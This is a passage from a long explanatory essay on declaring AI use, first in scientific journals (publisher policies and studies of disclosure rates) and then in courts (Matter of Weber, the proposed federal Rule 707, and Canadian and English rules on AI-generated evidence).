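Publishers also disagree about where to put the declaration. Science banned AI-generated text in January 2023, then began to allow it with disclosure that November. JAMA revised its rules in August 2026. According to Manusights, a company that checks manuscripts, JAMA now has authors report AI used to create, revise or format content. Editage, an editing company, says that JAMA exempts some use of standard writing tools. *Cutting-edge AI tools revolutionizing scientific research in life sciences* summarizes COPE's position.

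| Policy | Would the doctor declare the reorganised Discussion? | Where |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Yes | Cover letter, and the appropriate section of the paper |
| COPE | Yes | Materials and Methods |
| Elsevier | Yes | A separate section just before the references |
| Nature | Not if the chatbot only improved readability and style | Methods, or a suitable alternative |
| Science | Yes | Cover letter and acknowledgments, with the full prompt and version in the Methods |
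| JAMA | Probably, as a revision of content | Acknowledgment section |

Because journals' rules differ, an author who resubmits a rejected paper to another journal may have to move or rewrite the declaration. The differences also make declarations harder to count, because a researcher who searches only the acknowledgments will miss those in Elsevier's journals.

The policies agree more closely on what a declaration should contain. ICMJE's *V. Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* calls for authors to state which tool they used and for what purpose. Elsevier also asks for the extent of their oversight. It offers a template in which authors name the tool and their reason for using it, then state that they reviewed the content and take full responsibility for it. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* reports on interviews with journal editors in health professions education.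 Most expected a declaration to include the tool, the task and a statement of responsibility, but they often found these missing or in the wrong place.

A 2026 medical review, *Foreign Body Ingestion in Children*, has a fuller declaration than most. Its authors used ChatGPT 5.5 in July to reorganise sections, rephrase passages and help lay out tables. They say they did not use it to analyse data, interpret findings, draw conclusions or alter images, and that they themselves chose and verified the references. The list of excluded tasks is useful because it shows the limits of the AI's role, which "to improve readability" alone would not.

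The authors give less reason to trust the output. They say that they critically reviewed and verified the entire manuscript, but not how. That is probably enough for help with wording, because readers can judge the wording themselves, but they can't judge an analysis they never see.

Elsevier tells authors to keep a separate record of which tool and model they used and how. The record may include prompts, outputs and drafts with tracked changes, and editors can ask to see it. *Disclosure is not documentation* argues for this distinction between a statement of use and a record of it. The arrangement resembles the FDA's option of leaving a credibility report in the sponsor's files, and both have the weakness that the record is useful only if somebody asks for it.

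### Who answers for errors

The human authors are responsible for everything in the paper, including whatever the AI wrote. ICMJE's *A. Use of AI by Authors* says that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. COPE adds that a tool cannot manage conflicts of interest or handle copyright agreements. Elsevier's policy requires every author to be able to approve the final version, agree to its submission, and make sure somebody investigates any question about its accuracy.

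If a reader reports two years later that the doctor's readmission figures are inconsistent, the editor needs a person who can go back to the hospital records, explain the discrepancy and correct the paper. The chatbot can't do any of this, and its developer may have withdrawn that version by then.

The same applies to smaller mistakes. If the chatbot invented a reference and the doctor left it in, she is responsible, and an Elsevier journal may reject the paper. RheumNow, a rheumatology news site, reports that editors have seen more AI-generated submissions with inaccurate or non-existent citations. It also reports that JAMA's August update restricts the use of AI for references, opinion pieces and letters. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) says that JAMA explains the reasons for its prohibitions, which should help authors apply them to cases the rules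 don't mention.

A list of authors also shows who did the work, so leaving AI off it hides cases where AI did most of the work. In 2025 Stanford held a conference that required AI systems to be first authors, partly to make their contribution visible. But accountability seems the stronger consideration, since only a person can answer for the work and a declaration can describe what the AI did. With AI left off the list, readers depend on the declaration to learn what it contributed.

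A false or missing declaration can also count against an author. ICMJE says nondisclosure may require corrective action and may be misconduct in some circumstances, but it doesn't say which ones, so each journal has to decide.

### AI as a research method

The doctor's paper is about her prediction model, so readers would learn nothing new about the model from a line in the AI declaration. Elsevier's policy on writing does not restrict AI in research methods, but authors have to describe such tools in the Methods section, including the name, version and developer, so that others can reproduce the work.

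Some journals require more. *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a policy of the Philippine medical journal PJOHNS, covers chatbots that carry out analysis, write code or produce tables and figures of results. Authors must give the full prompt, the time and date of the query, and the tool's version, and must mention the use in both the abstract and the Methods. The abstract is a good place for it because many people read only that.

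Reporting standards are more detailed than any publisher's policy. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test models for predicting patients' outcomes. To follow it, the doctor would report where her patient records came from, how she handled missing values, how she decided how many patients to include, and whether she assessed the model's fairness to different groups. She would also report the model's performance with confidence intervals and say whether others can get the code. Much of this matches the FDA's credibility assessment plan. A separate checklist, TRIPOD-LLM, covers studies of language models.

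A reporting standard is only meant to make a study easier to judge. The doctor could report all 27 items faithfully and still have a poor model, such as one that missed half of the patients who came back.

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, give a good example of disclosing AI use in writing separately from AI use in method. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify thousands of journal policies and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the results, and people settled the disagreements. They published the prompts, and separately declared that they had used three models to polish some of the language.

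Even this declaration has flaws. If both models misread a policy in the same way, there was no disagreement for anyone to settle. The same problem arises when an AI grader comes from the same family as the model it grades. He and Bu also say they used "Claude 3.8 Sonnet", a version that Anthropic does not appear to have released. Authors should copy the model version from a log rather than rely on memory, because readers need it to repeat the work.

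### What authors declare in published papers

To find out whether journals' AI policies change what authors do, He and Bu looked up the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 1,529 had no identifiable policy, 27 banned AI, and 2 allowed it without requiring disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

They then estimated how much AI-generated text appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published from January 2021 to June 2025. Their main method treats the adjectives in a group of abstracts as a mixture of two patterns:

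observed frequencies = *α* × AI pattern + (1 − *α*) × human pattern

The method finds the AI share, *α*, that fits best. Suppose an adjective appears in 1% of abstracts written by people, 11% of abstracts written by AI, and 3% of this month's abstracts. An AI share of 20% would explain that. One adjective proves little, since it can come into fashion for other reasons, so the method combines all of them.

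The AI share rose sharply from 2023, at about the same rate in journals with and without AI policies. The difference was not statistically significant, and three other ways of detecting AI text showed similar trends. Bradford quotes Bu in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* as saying that researchers "are voting with their keyboards".

This is weak evidence that the policies failed, because nearly all of them ask authors to disclose AI use, not to avoid it. The number of authors who disclosed it is a better test. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI use, or about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. In that quarter, the estimated AI share was about 40 times the disclosure rate, which implies roughly 17%.

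The denominator of the 0.1% figure includes papers whose authors never used AI, so the figure is not a compliance rate. If 10% of the authors had used AI in a way that they had to declare, 76 declarations would mean a compliance rate of about 1%, which is still very low but ten times as high.

The ratio of 40 to 1 needs similar care. The method estimates a share for a group of papers without identifying which ones contain AI text, so He and Bu can't check whether those papers included a declaration. It also can't distinguish light polishing, which some journals exempt, from whole paragraphs written by a chatbot. If half of the detected use was exempt, the ratio would fall to about 20 to 1.

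He and Bu counted declarations in the methods and acknowledgments sections, so they may have missed some in the separate section that Elsevier uses. Their full texts came disproportionately from open-access publishers. They also didn't know when each journal had introduced its policy, so their sample probably includes papers submitted before the journal had one.

Two-thirds of the 76 declarations appeared in journals with policies, but about 70% of all the journals had policies, so having one made no obvious difference. With only 76 declarations and no breakdown of how many of the 75,172 papers appeared in each kind of journal, we can't tell from this comparison whether policies increase declarations.

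AI use has probably grown a lot since. Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimates that 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed signs of it by the end of 2025. This figure counts papers with any excess of words that language models favour, so it will be higher than an estimate of how much text is AI-generated. Authors had probably used a language model for 68% of paragraphs in Discussion sections, compared with 32% in Methods sections. Kobak argues that no earlier method gave reliable estimates, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the ratio of 40 to 1.

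### What authors declare when a journal asks them

Two groups of medical journals ask authors directly whether they used AI. The JAMA Network, which publishes 13 journals, began requiring an answer in August 2023. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, a conference abstract by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, reports that authors declared AI use for 2,257 of 82,829 manuscripts (2.7%). The letter published later covers more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted up to October 2025. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) reports an overall rate of 3.3%, which rose from 1.71% at the start of the period to 5.97% at the end.

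BMJ Group made its question about AI use compulsory in April 2024. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) examined 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals over the next seven months and found AI use declared in 5.7%. The monthly rate rose from 4.5% in April to 7.3% in October. Most authors who declared AI use had used it to improve their writing, and nearly a third of them did not name the tool.

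AlFayyad and colleagues contrast their 5.7% with surveys in which 28% to 76% of researchers said they used AI, but those surveys asked about research in general. A scientist who uses a chatbot to plan experiments would answer yes in such a survey, and could still honestly declare no AI use in a particular manuscript. The gap therefore suggests underreporting, but we can't tell from it how much there is.

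The JAMA study also shows why a declaration should include grounds. Perlis and colleagues disclose in the abstract that they used Llama 3.3 on 13 June 2025 to sort authors' reasons for using AI, and they name the person responsible, but they give no error rate for the sorting. The share of declared uses that were for language and editing was 50% in the abstract and 67.7% in the letter. The letter has roughly 1,200 more declarations, but nearly all of them would have to be about language to produce that rise, so it is more likely that the sorting changed. Anyone who wants to know how often authors use AI for statistics would need to know which version was more accurate.

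To measure compliance properly, researchers have to match each declaration to signs of AI use in the same paper. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* for 7,251 articles published in JAMA Network Open from January 2022 to March 2025. They ran each article through a commercial detector and searched its acknowledgments for the names of language models.

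| | Declared AI writing help | No declaration found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector | 6 | 189 | 195 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 7,047 | 7,056 |
| Total | 15 | 7,236 | 7,251 |

Only 6 of the 195 flagged articles, or 3.1%, had a declaration. Some flags were wrong, because the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles in the months before chatbots became popular. If it wrongly flagged 1% of all articles, about 70 of the 195 flags would be false. The detector also missed 9 of the 15 articles whose authors said they had used AI, though some of those authors may have used very little.

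The 3.1% is probably also too low for other reasons. The sample begins 19 months before the JAMA Network required declarations, and a search for product names would miss an author who wrote only "an AI tool". But even if only half of the flagged articles contained AI text that the authors had to declare, the compliance rate would be about 6%.

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) found a smaller gap when it ran a detector on manuscripts submitted to its journals. It flagged 23% of abstracts from 2024, and fewer than 25% of authors who used AI disclosed it, although the publisher required them to (Price, 2025, *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*). In the first half of 2025, the AACR flagged the abstracts of 36% of manuscripts, and authors declared AI use in 9% of all submissions, a ratio of 4 to 1 compared with He and Bu's 40 to 1. Readers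 don't always see a declaration made to the editor, and they never see one made with a rejected manuscript, which may explain part of the difference.

Nearly half of journal authors in an Oxford University Press survey said they did not acknowledge the full extent of their AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers 'not fully disclosing' AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026).

### Whether a compulsory question raises disclosure

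A compulsory question should help in principle, because an author who used a chatbot would have to falsely tick "no" to avoid declaring it, rather than just forget to add a declaration. Perlis also thinks disclosing AI use makes authors consider, at least briefly, that they are responsible for the content.

There is no good test of whether asking for declarations works. JAMA and BMJ began counting declarations only when they began asking for them, so they have no earlier rate for comparison. The alternative is to compare different journals. Two papers use smaller samples of published articles. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* covers empirical papers in medical education, and *Lexical Diffusion* covers one ophthalmology journal from January 2024 to May 2026. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) covers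 two large computer science conferences, ICLR and EMNLP.

| Papers | Share with a declaration |
|---|---|
| Leading journals, all fields, published since 2023 | 0.1% |
| Medical education journals, published | 2.5% (51 of 2,046) |
| One ophthalmology journal, published | 4.4% (28 of 633) |
| JAMA Network, submitted, with a compulsory question | 3.3% |
| BMJ Group, submitted, with a compulsory question | 5.7% |
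| EMNLP, main and Findings papers | 40% |
| ICLR, submitted | 64% |

The JAMA and BMJ rates are far above the 0.1% for journals in general, but not much above the rates in the two smaller medical samples. Submitted manuscripts also differ from published ones, and the rates cover different periods. A compulsory question probably raises disclosure somewhat, but the AACR's results show that many authors still don't declare AI use when required to. ICMJE warns editors that authors may not disclose AI use when asked.

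Computer scientists disclose AI use far more than doctors do, even though *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* notes that neither conference strictly enforced its policy. Perhaps authors who work on language models aren't ashamed to use them. If so, colleagues' views of AI affect disclosure more than the wording of the question does.

A high declaration rate does not guarantee useful declarations. One statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. It included everything a reader might expect, even an assurance that the authors had developed all the ideas themselves, but 95 groups of authors are unlikely to have used AI in the same way. Authors would find it harder to reuse a stock paragraph if they had to list on a form which sections the AI had changed.

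Several journals are making it harder for authors to leave AI use undeclared. JMIR (2023) updated its policy in October 2026 to ask about AI use in a dedicated question at submission, and it publishes the answer with the paper. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, announced in November that every paper in their two journals must carry an explicit AI disclosure statement. *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* recommends that every manuscript state whether the authors used generative AI. If every paper must include a statement, readers can see when one is missing. Under most current policies, they can't tell whether an author who declares nothing used no AI or used it without disclosing it.

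A journal could find out which version of the question works best by randomly assigning versions to authors. This is feasible, since ICML, another computer science conference, ran a randomised experiment in 2026 on rules for reviewers' use of language models. The journal would need to run a detector on each group's manuscripts, because authors who declare trivial uses as a precaution could also raise the declaration rate.

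### Why authors stay silent

Some authors don't realise that they have to declare anything. In *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, a reply to a reader's letter, the JAMA researchers suggest that authors may disagree about which uses they should disclose. This is understandable, since publishers disagree about whether copy editing counts.

Other authors may fear the consequences of disclosing AI use. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that journals do not make clear how they evaluate a disclosure, so authors may worry that a polished manuscript will get a lower score if they admit to using AI. They may also worry that if they don't use AI, an editor will hold their clumsy English against them.

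Experiments suggest that the fear of a penalty is reasonable. Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments on people in various roles, including professors, analysts and artists, and found that those who disclosed AI use were trusted less than those who did not. The penalty appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so journals may not remove it by requiring disclosure. But people were trusted even less when somebody else exposed their AI use. In four experiments with 4,439 participants, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found that people who used AI at work expected others to think them less competent and less motivated, and that others did think this.

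Neither team studied editors judging research papers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) summarises evidence from real peer review, in which Sharma, Joachims and Dean found that human reviewers rated weak papers lower when a detector found AI text in them, but did not penalise strong papers in the same way. The researchers measured detected AI text, not declared AI use, so the reviewers may have been reacting to bland prose rather than to knowing that AI wrote it. The result is still somewhat reassuring for an author with a strong paper.

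At the JAMA Network, manuscripts with declared AI use were more likely to be rejected or withdrawn before review. This doesn't show that declaring AI use hurt them, because writers of weaker papers may use AI more, and declarations were more common for letters and opinion pieces than for original research.

A simple calculation shows how even a small penalty can discourage disclosure. Suppose the Lisbon doctor thinks that her paper has a 20% chance of acceptance if she says nothing and 18% if she declares the chatbot. If she stays silent and the journal finds out, it rejects the paper. With a probability *q* of discovery, silence gives her a better chance whenever

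0.20 × (1 − *q*) > 0.18

which is true if *q* is below 10%. Damage to her reputation would lower that threshold, and her conscience may settle the matter anyway. But *Disclosure is not documentation* reports that AI detectors are too inaccurate to be the only basis for a finding of misconduct, so a dishonest author could reasonably expect to get away with it.

Better detection would raise *q*, but it would also lead journals to accuse some innocent authors, perhaps more often those writing in a second language. Reducing the penalty for declaring AI use is safer. If the doctor faced no penalty for declaring it, even a tiny chance of discovery would make honesty the better choice.

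A fuller declaration might reduce the penalty. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) discusses a study in which non-experts judged research that had used a language model. It suggests that stating only that AI was used can lead readers to think less of the researcher before they know how she checked the output. The doctor might therefore do better to declare both that she used a chatbot and that a colleague compared the translated paragraphs with the Portuguese originals.

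Editors can also promise not to hold AI use against authors. Jackson and colleagues write that there should be no "penalty" for it at their journals. Authors can't check such a promise unless the journal publishes figures. The European Association of Science Editors, in its *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024), already asks journals to monitor whether their AI policies are followed and to report on this regularly. Journals could include in those reports the acceptance rates for papers with and without declared AI use, ideally comparing papers that reviewers scored similarly.

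## Telling a court that evidence came from AI

A court may want to know whether lawyers used AI to help draft the documents they file, and whether they or their experts used it to produce some of the evidence. Mistakes in drafting are usually easier to catch than mistakes in evidence. If a chatbot invents a precedent, the judge can look for the case and find that it doesn't exist, but a damages figure it miscalculated may look plausible to everyone.

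American rules on drafting vary from court to court. In September 2026, California passed S.B. 574, which will require lawyers to disclose AI use in court filings and personally verify every citation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Medeiros and Ross, in *AI in Litigation*. The federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, plans no AI-specific orders, but one of its judges has warned that lawyers who cite non-existent cases should expect sanctions (Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*). Federal civil Rule 11 already makes lawyers answerable for what they sign. On 21 October, a federal committee was due to consider adding an AI certification to the rule, and the agenda papers recommended against it. That recommendation seems right for citations, because checking every one protects the court whether or not anyone discloses the use of AI.

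### Matter of Weber

Owen Weber, the beneficiary of a family trust in New York, complained that his aunt, the trustee, had kept a house in the Bahamas when she should have sold it and invested the money. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what $250,000 would have earned in a Vanguard index fund from the end of 2004. Ranson testified that he had cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. He could not recall what he had typed, name the sources Copilot had used, or explain how it reached an answer.

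In *Matter of Weber*, Schopf (2024) decided the dispute as a surrogate, a judge who handles wills and trusts. He asked Copilot on three court computers to calculate the value of the same investment on 31 January 2021.

| Computer | Copilot's answer |
|---|---|
| First | $949,070.97 |
| Second | $948,209.63 |
| Third | A little more than $951,000 |

The answers differ by about 0.3%. Schopf accepted that this was not much, but thought that any variation called into question Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence. Agreement would not have shown that the answer was right, because a chatbot can make the same mistake three times. A better test would have been to compare the growth implied by the three answers, about 8.6% or 8.7% a year, with the fund's published returns. The opinion contains no such comparison.

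Schopf also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for use in court, and it replied that experts should verify them. This was sensible advice, but a chatbot's description of its own reliability is poor evidence of whether it is reliable.

Ranson's use of Copilot did not decide the case. Schopf had already found that Weber had not proved any breach of duty, and he had rejected Ranson's figures for reasons unrelated to AI. Ranson's calculation started from a date more than three years before the trust owned the house, and it left out the $485,000 from the house's sale in 2022. He also skipped the analysis he called the industry standard because it would have cost too much. A full account of what Copilot did would not have revealed any of these errors.

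Schopf nevertheless said that a lawyer must disclose the use of AI before introducing evidence that an AI system has generated, and that the evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing. New York's *Frye* test asks whether a scientific method is generally accepted in its field. Ranson insisted that tools like Copilot were accepted among people who advise on trusts, but he could not name a publication that supported him. Schopf contrasted this with *People v. Wakefield*, in which New York's highest court accepted a DNA analysis program after experts had explained its mathematics and pointed to peer-reviewed studies.

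The duty may not cover what Ranson did, because it applies to evidence "generated by" AI, and Schopf separately defines material that people prepare with AI's assistance. A later expert who only checked a figure with a chatbot could argue that the chatbot had merely assisted. The ruling also comes from a trial-level court, so it does not bind other courts.

A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, objects to a special duty for AI. Experts already have to explain their methods, and one who calculated returns in a spreadsheet would probably have to hand it over, so a reminder to show their work would have been enough. This criticism is fair where the other side knows what to ask for. But unlike a spreadsheet, which preserves the calculation, a chatbot exchange may leave no record unless the expert saves it. Only a handful of courts have decided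 which of an expert's prompts can enter the record, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). An expert would be wise to keep the prompt, the answer and the model version until the case is over.

### How Rule 707 would work

Weber's opponents could at least question Ranson. In federal courts, Rule 702 requires the judge to find an expert's method reliable before the jury hears the opinion. If the expert relied on AI, the judge examines that too. The rule does not clearly apply when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer, for example, from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

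National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) explains that a party offering AI output this way generally has to show only that it is relevant and authentic. Authentic means that the output is what the party claims it is. A printout from a face-recognition program can be authentic even if the program identified the wrong person.

The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed to close this gap with a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. The rule would apply Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human would have counted as expert testimony. The committee gave the example of a malpractice case with an AI report that concludes a doctor missed a diagnosis (National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*).

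In a hypothetical robbery case, the police run a picture from a shop's camera through a face-recognition system, which matches it to the defendant. An officer who only ran the search will present the result in court.

| Requirement | What the prosecutor would need to show |
|---|---|
| It helps the jury | The system can tell the jurors something they couldn't judge by looking at the picture |
| It rests on sufficient facts or data | The picture is clear enough, and the training data included enough people like the defendant |
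| It comes from reliable principles and methods | The system has a low error rate in proper tests |
| The methods were reliably applied to this case | The officer used the system in the way the testers did, on a picture of similar quality |

To get the evidence admitted under this test, the prosecutor has to persuade the judge that each requirement is more likely than not to be met, and she can't do that without revealing how the system was trained and tested. The test doesn't order her to disclose anything, but if she says nothing, the evidence stays out, so the party that has the information is the one that loses by withholding it. By contrast, an author who leaves a chatbot out of a journal's AI declaration usually gets published anyway, which helps explain why so few authors declare one.

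It would also bring out details that a declaration might omit. Suppose the system wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons. If the police compared the picture with 500,000 photographs, they should expect about 50 false matches. The defence therefore needs to know how many photographs the police searched as well as the error rate, and a judge who asks about both the method and its application would hear both numbers.

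The main weakness is that the rule applies only when a party acknowledges that the evidence came from AI. An expert who passed off a chatbot's estimate as his own would avoid it, so a duty like the one in *Weber* would still be useful. The committee has a separate draft, Rule 901(c), for deepfakes, which are realistic fakes offered as genuine. A party who alleged a deepfake would first have to produce some evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. Evidence of fabrication could be hard to produce. N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA* quotes an OpenAI policy adviser who doubts that there will be a scientific way to detect AI-generated images in future.

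### The arguments over Rule 707

The committee received 59 written comments on Rule 707 by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. These figures come from minutes attached to the committee chair's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026).

Participants disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. The Department of Justice thinks it has not yet appeared in court, and would prefer to have no Rule 707. A witness whose testimony U.S. Courts published for a January hearing had searched the case law and found no example of a party offering generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The federal defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer, said they were already seeing such evidence. They were concerned about AI tools that go through data copied from a phone and infer, for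 instance, who was working with whom. They did not object to software that only copies the data.

The defenders' account probably deserves more weight than the search. Judges rarely write opinions about evidence that nobody challenged, and most federal criminal cases end in guilty pleas. A problem could therefore be fairly common without showing up in a database of decisions.

Some opponents feared that the rule would backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that its text would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. Commenters also worried that lawyers would treat the rule as permission to leave out the expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who advised the committee, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She is right about the law, but a formal rule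 could still draw lawyers' attention to an option that few had considered. The objection therefore depends on how lawyers would behave, and nobody has much evidence on that.

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, a national lawyers' group, warned that the term could subject location data and surveillance footage to a test that courts had never applied to them. The published text exempted "simple scientific instruments" such as thermometers and scales, but critics found that phrase vague.

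Others objected that parties might have to pay technical experts to defend ordinary evidence, and that a rich litigant could demand hearings just to cause delay. But under the present rules, the robbery defendant's lawyer has to hire an expert herself if she wants to attack the face match, while the prosecutor can rely on the officer who ran the system. The proposed rule would move that cost to the side that chose to use the system.

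LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. The Department of Justice similarly argued that judges can already require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the proposal because AI output often does the job of expert testimony and should meet the same standard. Judges can make good use of their power to require an expert only if they realise one is needed, so a rule would help defendants whose judge or lawyer knows little about AI.

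A few commenters wanted standards for AI that were separate from Rule 702. The committee's reporter, who drafts its proposals, opposed this because the same output would then be judged by different standards depending on whether an expert presented it.

### What the committee decided in 2026

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It kept working on a revised draft, which made these changes:

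- The rule would cover "artificial intelligence", with a definition from a 2020 statute, and would no longer mention machine-generated evidence or simple instruments.
- A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.
- The party would have to give the other side reasonable notice, so that it had a fair opportunity to respond.
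- The rule would not apply to facts that a court can accept without proof, which could include distances on Google Maps.

The notice requirement makes the rule a partial disclosure duty, because the other side would learn about the AI evidence before trial. A draft note attached to the rule lists what a judge would usually consider, including whether the training data represent the people in the case and whether anyone validated the system in similar circumstances. The judge would also consider what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether the opponent has had access to it. The records factor alone would have counted strongly against Ranson's use of Copilot.

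The note says a judge should usually find that a system nobody can explain has not been proved reliable. The party offering the evidence can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and show, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. Similarly, the FDA's draft guidance does not ask a drug company to explain each prediction.

The committee discussed the draft with outside experts in Boston on 15 October. Panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts. The revised definition illustrates the difficulty because it covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, which could include a system that forecasts the weather as well as one that matches faces. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut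 As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules.

Rule 707 is therefore not in force, and it may never be. In May the committee noted that a deepfake rule published that summer could not take effect until December 2028. On the same timetable, Rule 707 could not take effect until December 2029 even if the committee revived it and published it in summer 2027. Meanwhile, American lawyers who want to challenge AI output offered without an expert have to use the existing rules.

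### Courts that order a declaration

Under a notice that the Federal Court of Canada issued in December 2023 and revised in May 2024, anyone who files a document prepared for litigation that contains AI-generated content must declare this in the first paragraph. The declaration can identify which paragraphs AI generated. It isn't needed when a person wrote the text, AI only criticised it or suggested changes, and the person then decided what to alter.

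Few people seem to comply. The Canadian legal press reported three or four declarations in nearly 28,000 filings in 2024. Like He and Bu's figure for journals, this is not a compliance rate. But if only 2% of the filings had contained AI-generated content, about 560 would have needed a declaration, and fewer than 1% of those would have had one. In *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), a lawyer's filing cited cases that the court could not find, and the lawyer acknowledged using an AI tool only after the court had asked several times.

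Lawyers have much the same reasons as journal authors for not disclosing their use of AI. Another problem is that the notice treats a paragraph of legal argument much like a paragraph of evidence, although a reader can check the argument by reading the cases it cites.

In early 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, consulted on rules that would treat legal arguments differently from evidence. It proposed no general declaration about AI use for documents such as legal arguments, as long as a named lawyer takes responsibility for them. For witness statements prepared for trial, the lawyer would have to declare that AI had not generated the content or altered, strengthened or rephrased the witness's evidence. Experts would have to identify and explain in their reports any use of AI beyond administrative work such as transcription.

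The witness-statement proposal is close to a ban, for good reason. A statement is supposed to record what a witness remembers, in their own words. If a chatbot changes "going fairly fast" to "travelling at excessive speed", it has changed the evidence, even if the sentence reads better. An expert's report is different because AI might improve the analysis, but the court needs to know how the expert used it.

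The council consulted on these terms. They would not bind anyone until the authorities that make court rules adopted them, so a lawyer should look for the council's final report before relying on them.

Ranson's cross-check shows how much the rules differ.

| Rule | Status | Would he have to disclose the cross-check? |
|---|---|---|
| *Matter of Weber* | Trial-level ruling, October 2024 | Unclear, because Copilot checked figures and may not have generated them |
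| Rule 707, revised draft | Not adopted | The rule would not apply, because an expert testified; Rule 702 would |
| Federal Court of Canada's notice | Issued 2023, revised 2024 | Probably not, if Copilot only checked his work |
| Civil Justice Council's proposal | Consultation, 2026 | Yes, with an explanation |

The English proposal is the only one that clearly covers him. It also puts the explanation in the expert's report, so the other side can read it and prepare questions before the hearing.

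### Testing by the other side

Once a party discloses that its evidence came from AI, the other side can provide the effective challenge that a bank must get from its own staff. An opposing lawyer is paid to win and doesn't mind embarrassing the model's builder. She can demand documents, question the expert under oath and hire her own expert. The judge hears both sides before deciding, which protects the model's owner from exaggerated criticism.

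Opponents can't cross-examine an AI system, though. Furman's committee suggests that they could introduce reports and data that undermine its output, or show that it has given inconsistent answers. Schopf did something similar when he repeated the question on three computers. The committee also wants judges to consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

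Access to the system can reveal much more. New York City's medical examiner used a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool to assess whether a suspect's DNA was in a mixed sample, and resisted giving defence lawyers the source code. In 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge who now sits on the evidence committee, ordered the laboratory to let the defence see it in one case. The defence's expert found that the program dropped some data from its calculations without notifying the user. The laboratory stood by its results, but the defence could not have raised the issue of the dropped data without seeing the code.

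Courts don't always give this access, because many developers treat their code as a trade secret. In *Wakefield*, a case about another DNA program, TrueAllele, New York's highest court upheld the conviction in 2022 although the defendant never got the source code. In 2021, a New Jersey appeals court had ruled that a different defendant's experts could inspect TrueAllele's code under a protective order, which forbids experts to use the secret material for anything else. The trade secret was the same in both cases, so the rulings differed because the judges gave different weight to the defendant's need to test the program.

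A protective order usually seems better than refusing access. Only the people who have to test the code see it, so the developer keeps its secret from competitors. A vendor may still refuse, and according to National Law Review, hearings under a revised Rule 707 would probably require the error rates, training data and validation studies that vendors are reluctant to provide. A party that can't get them might have to do without the evidence, which would give it a reason to choose a more open vendor next time.

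Source code also reveals less about systems that learn from data. Two face-recognition systems could run on identical code and make very different errors because their developers trained them on different photographs. In the robbery case, the defence might learn more by running a few thousand pictures of known people through the system than by reading its code. The committee recognises this in its draft note, where it asks whether opponents and independent evaluators can get meaningful research licences. Some licences may cost more than a defendant can pay, so some defendants would need funding to use a right to test the system.

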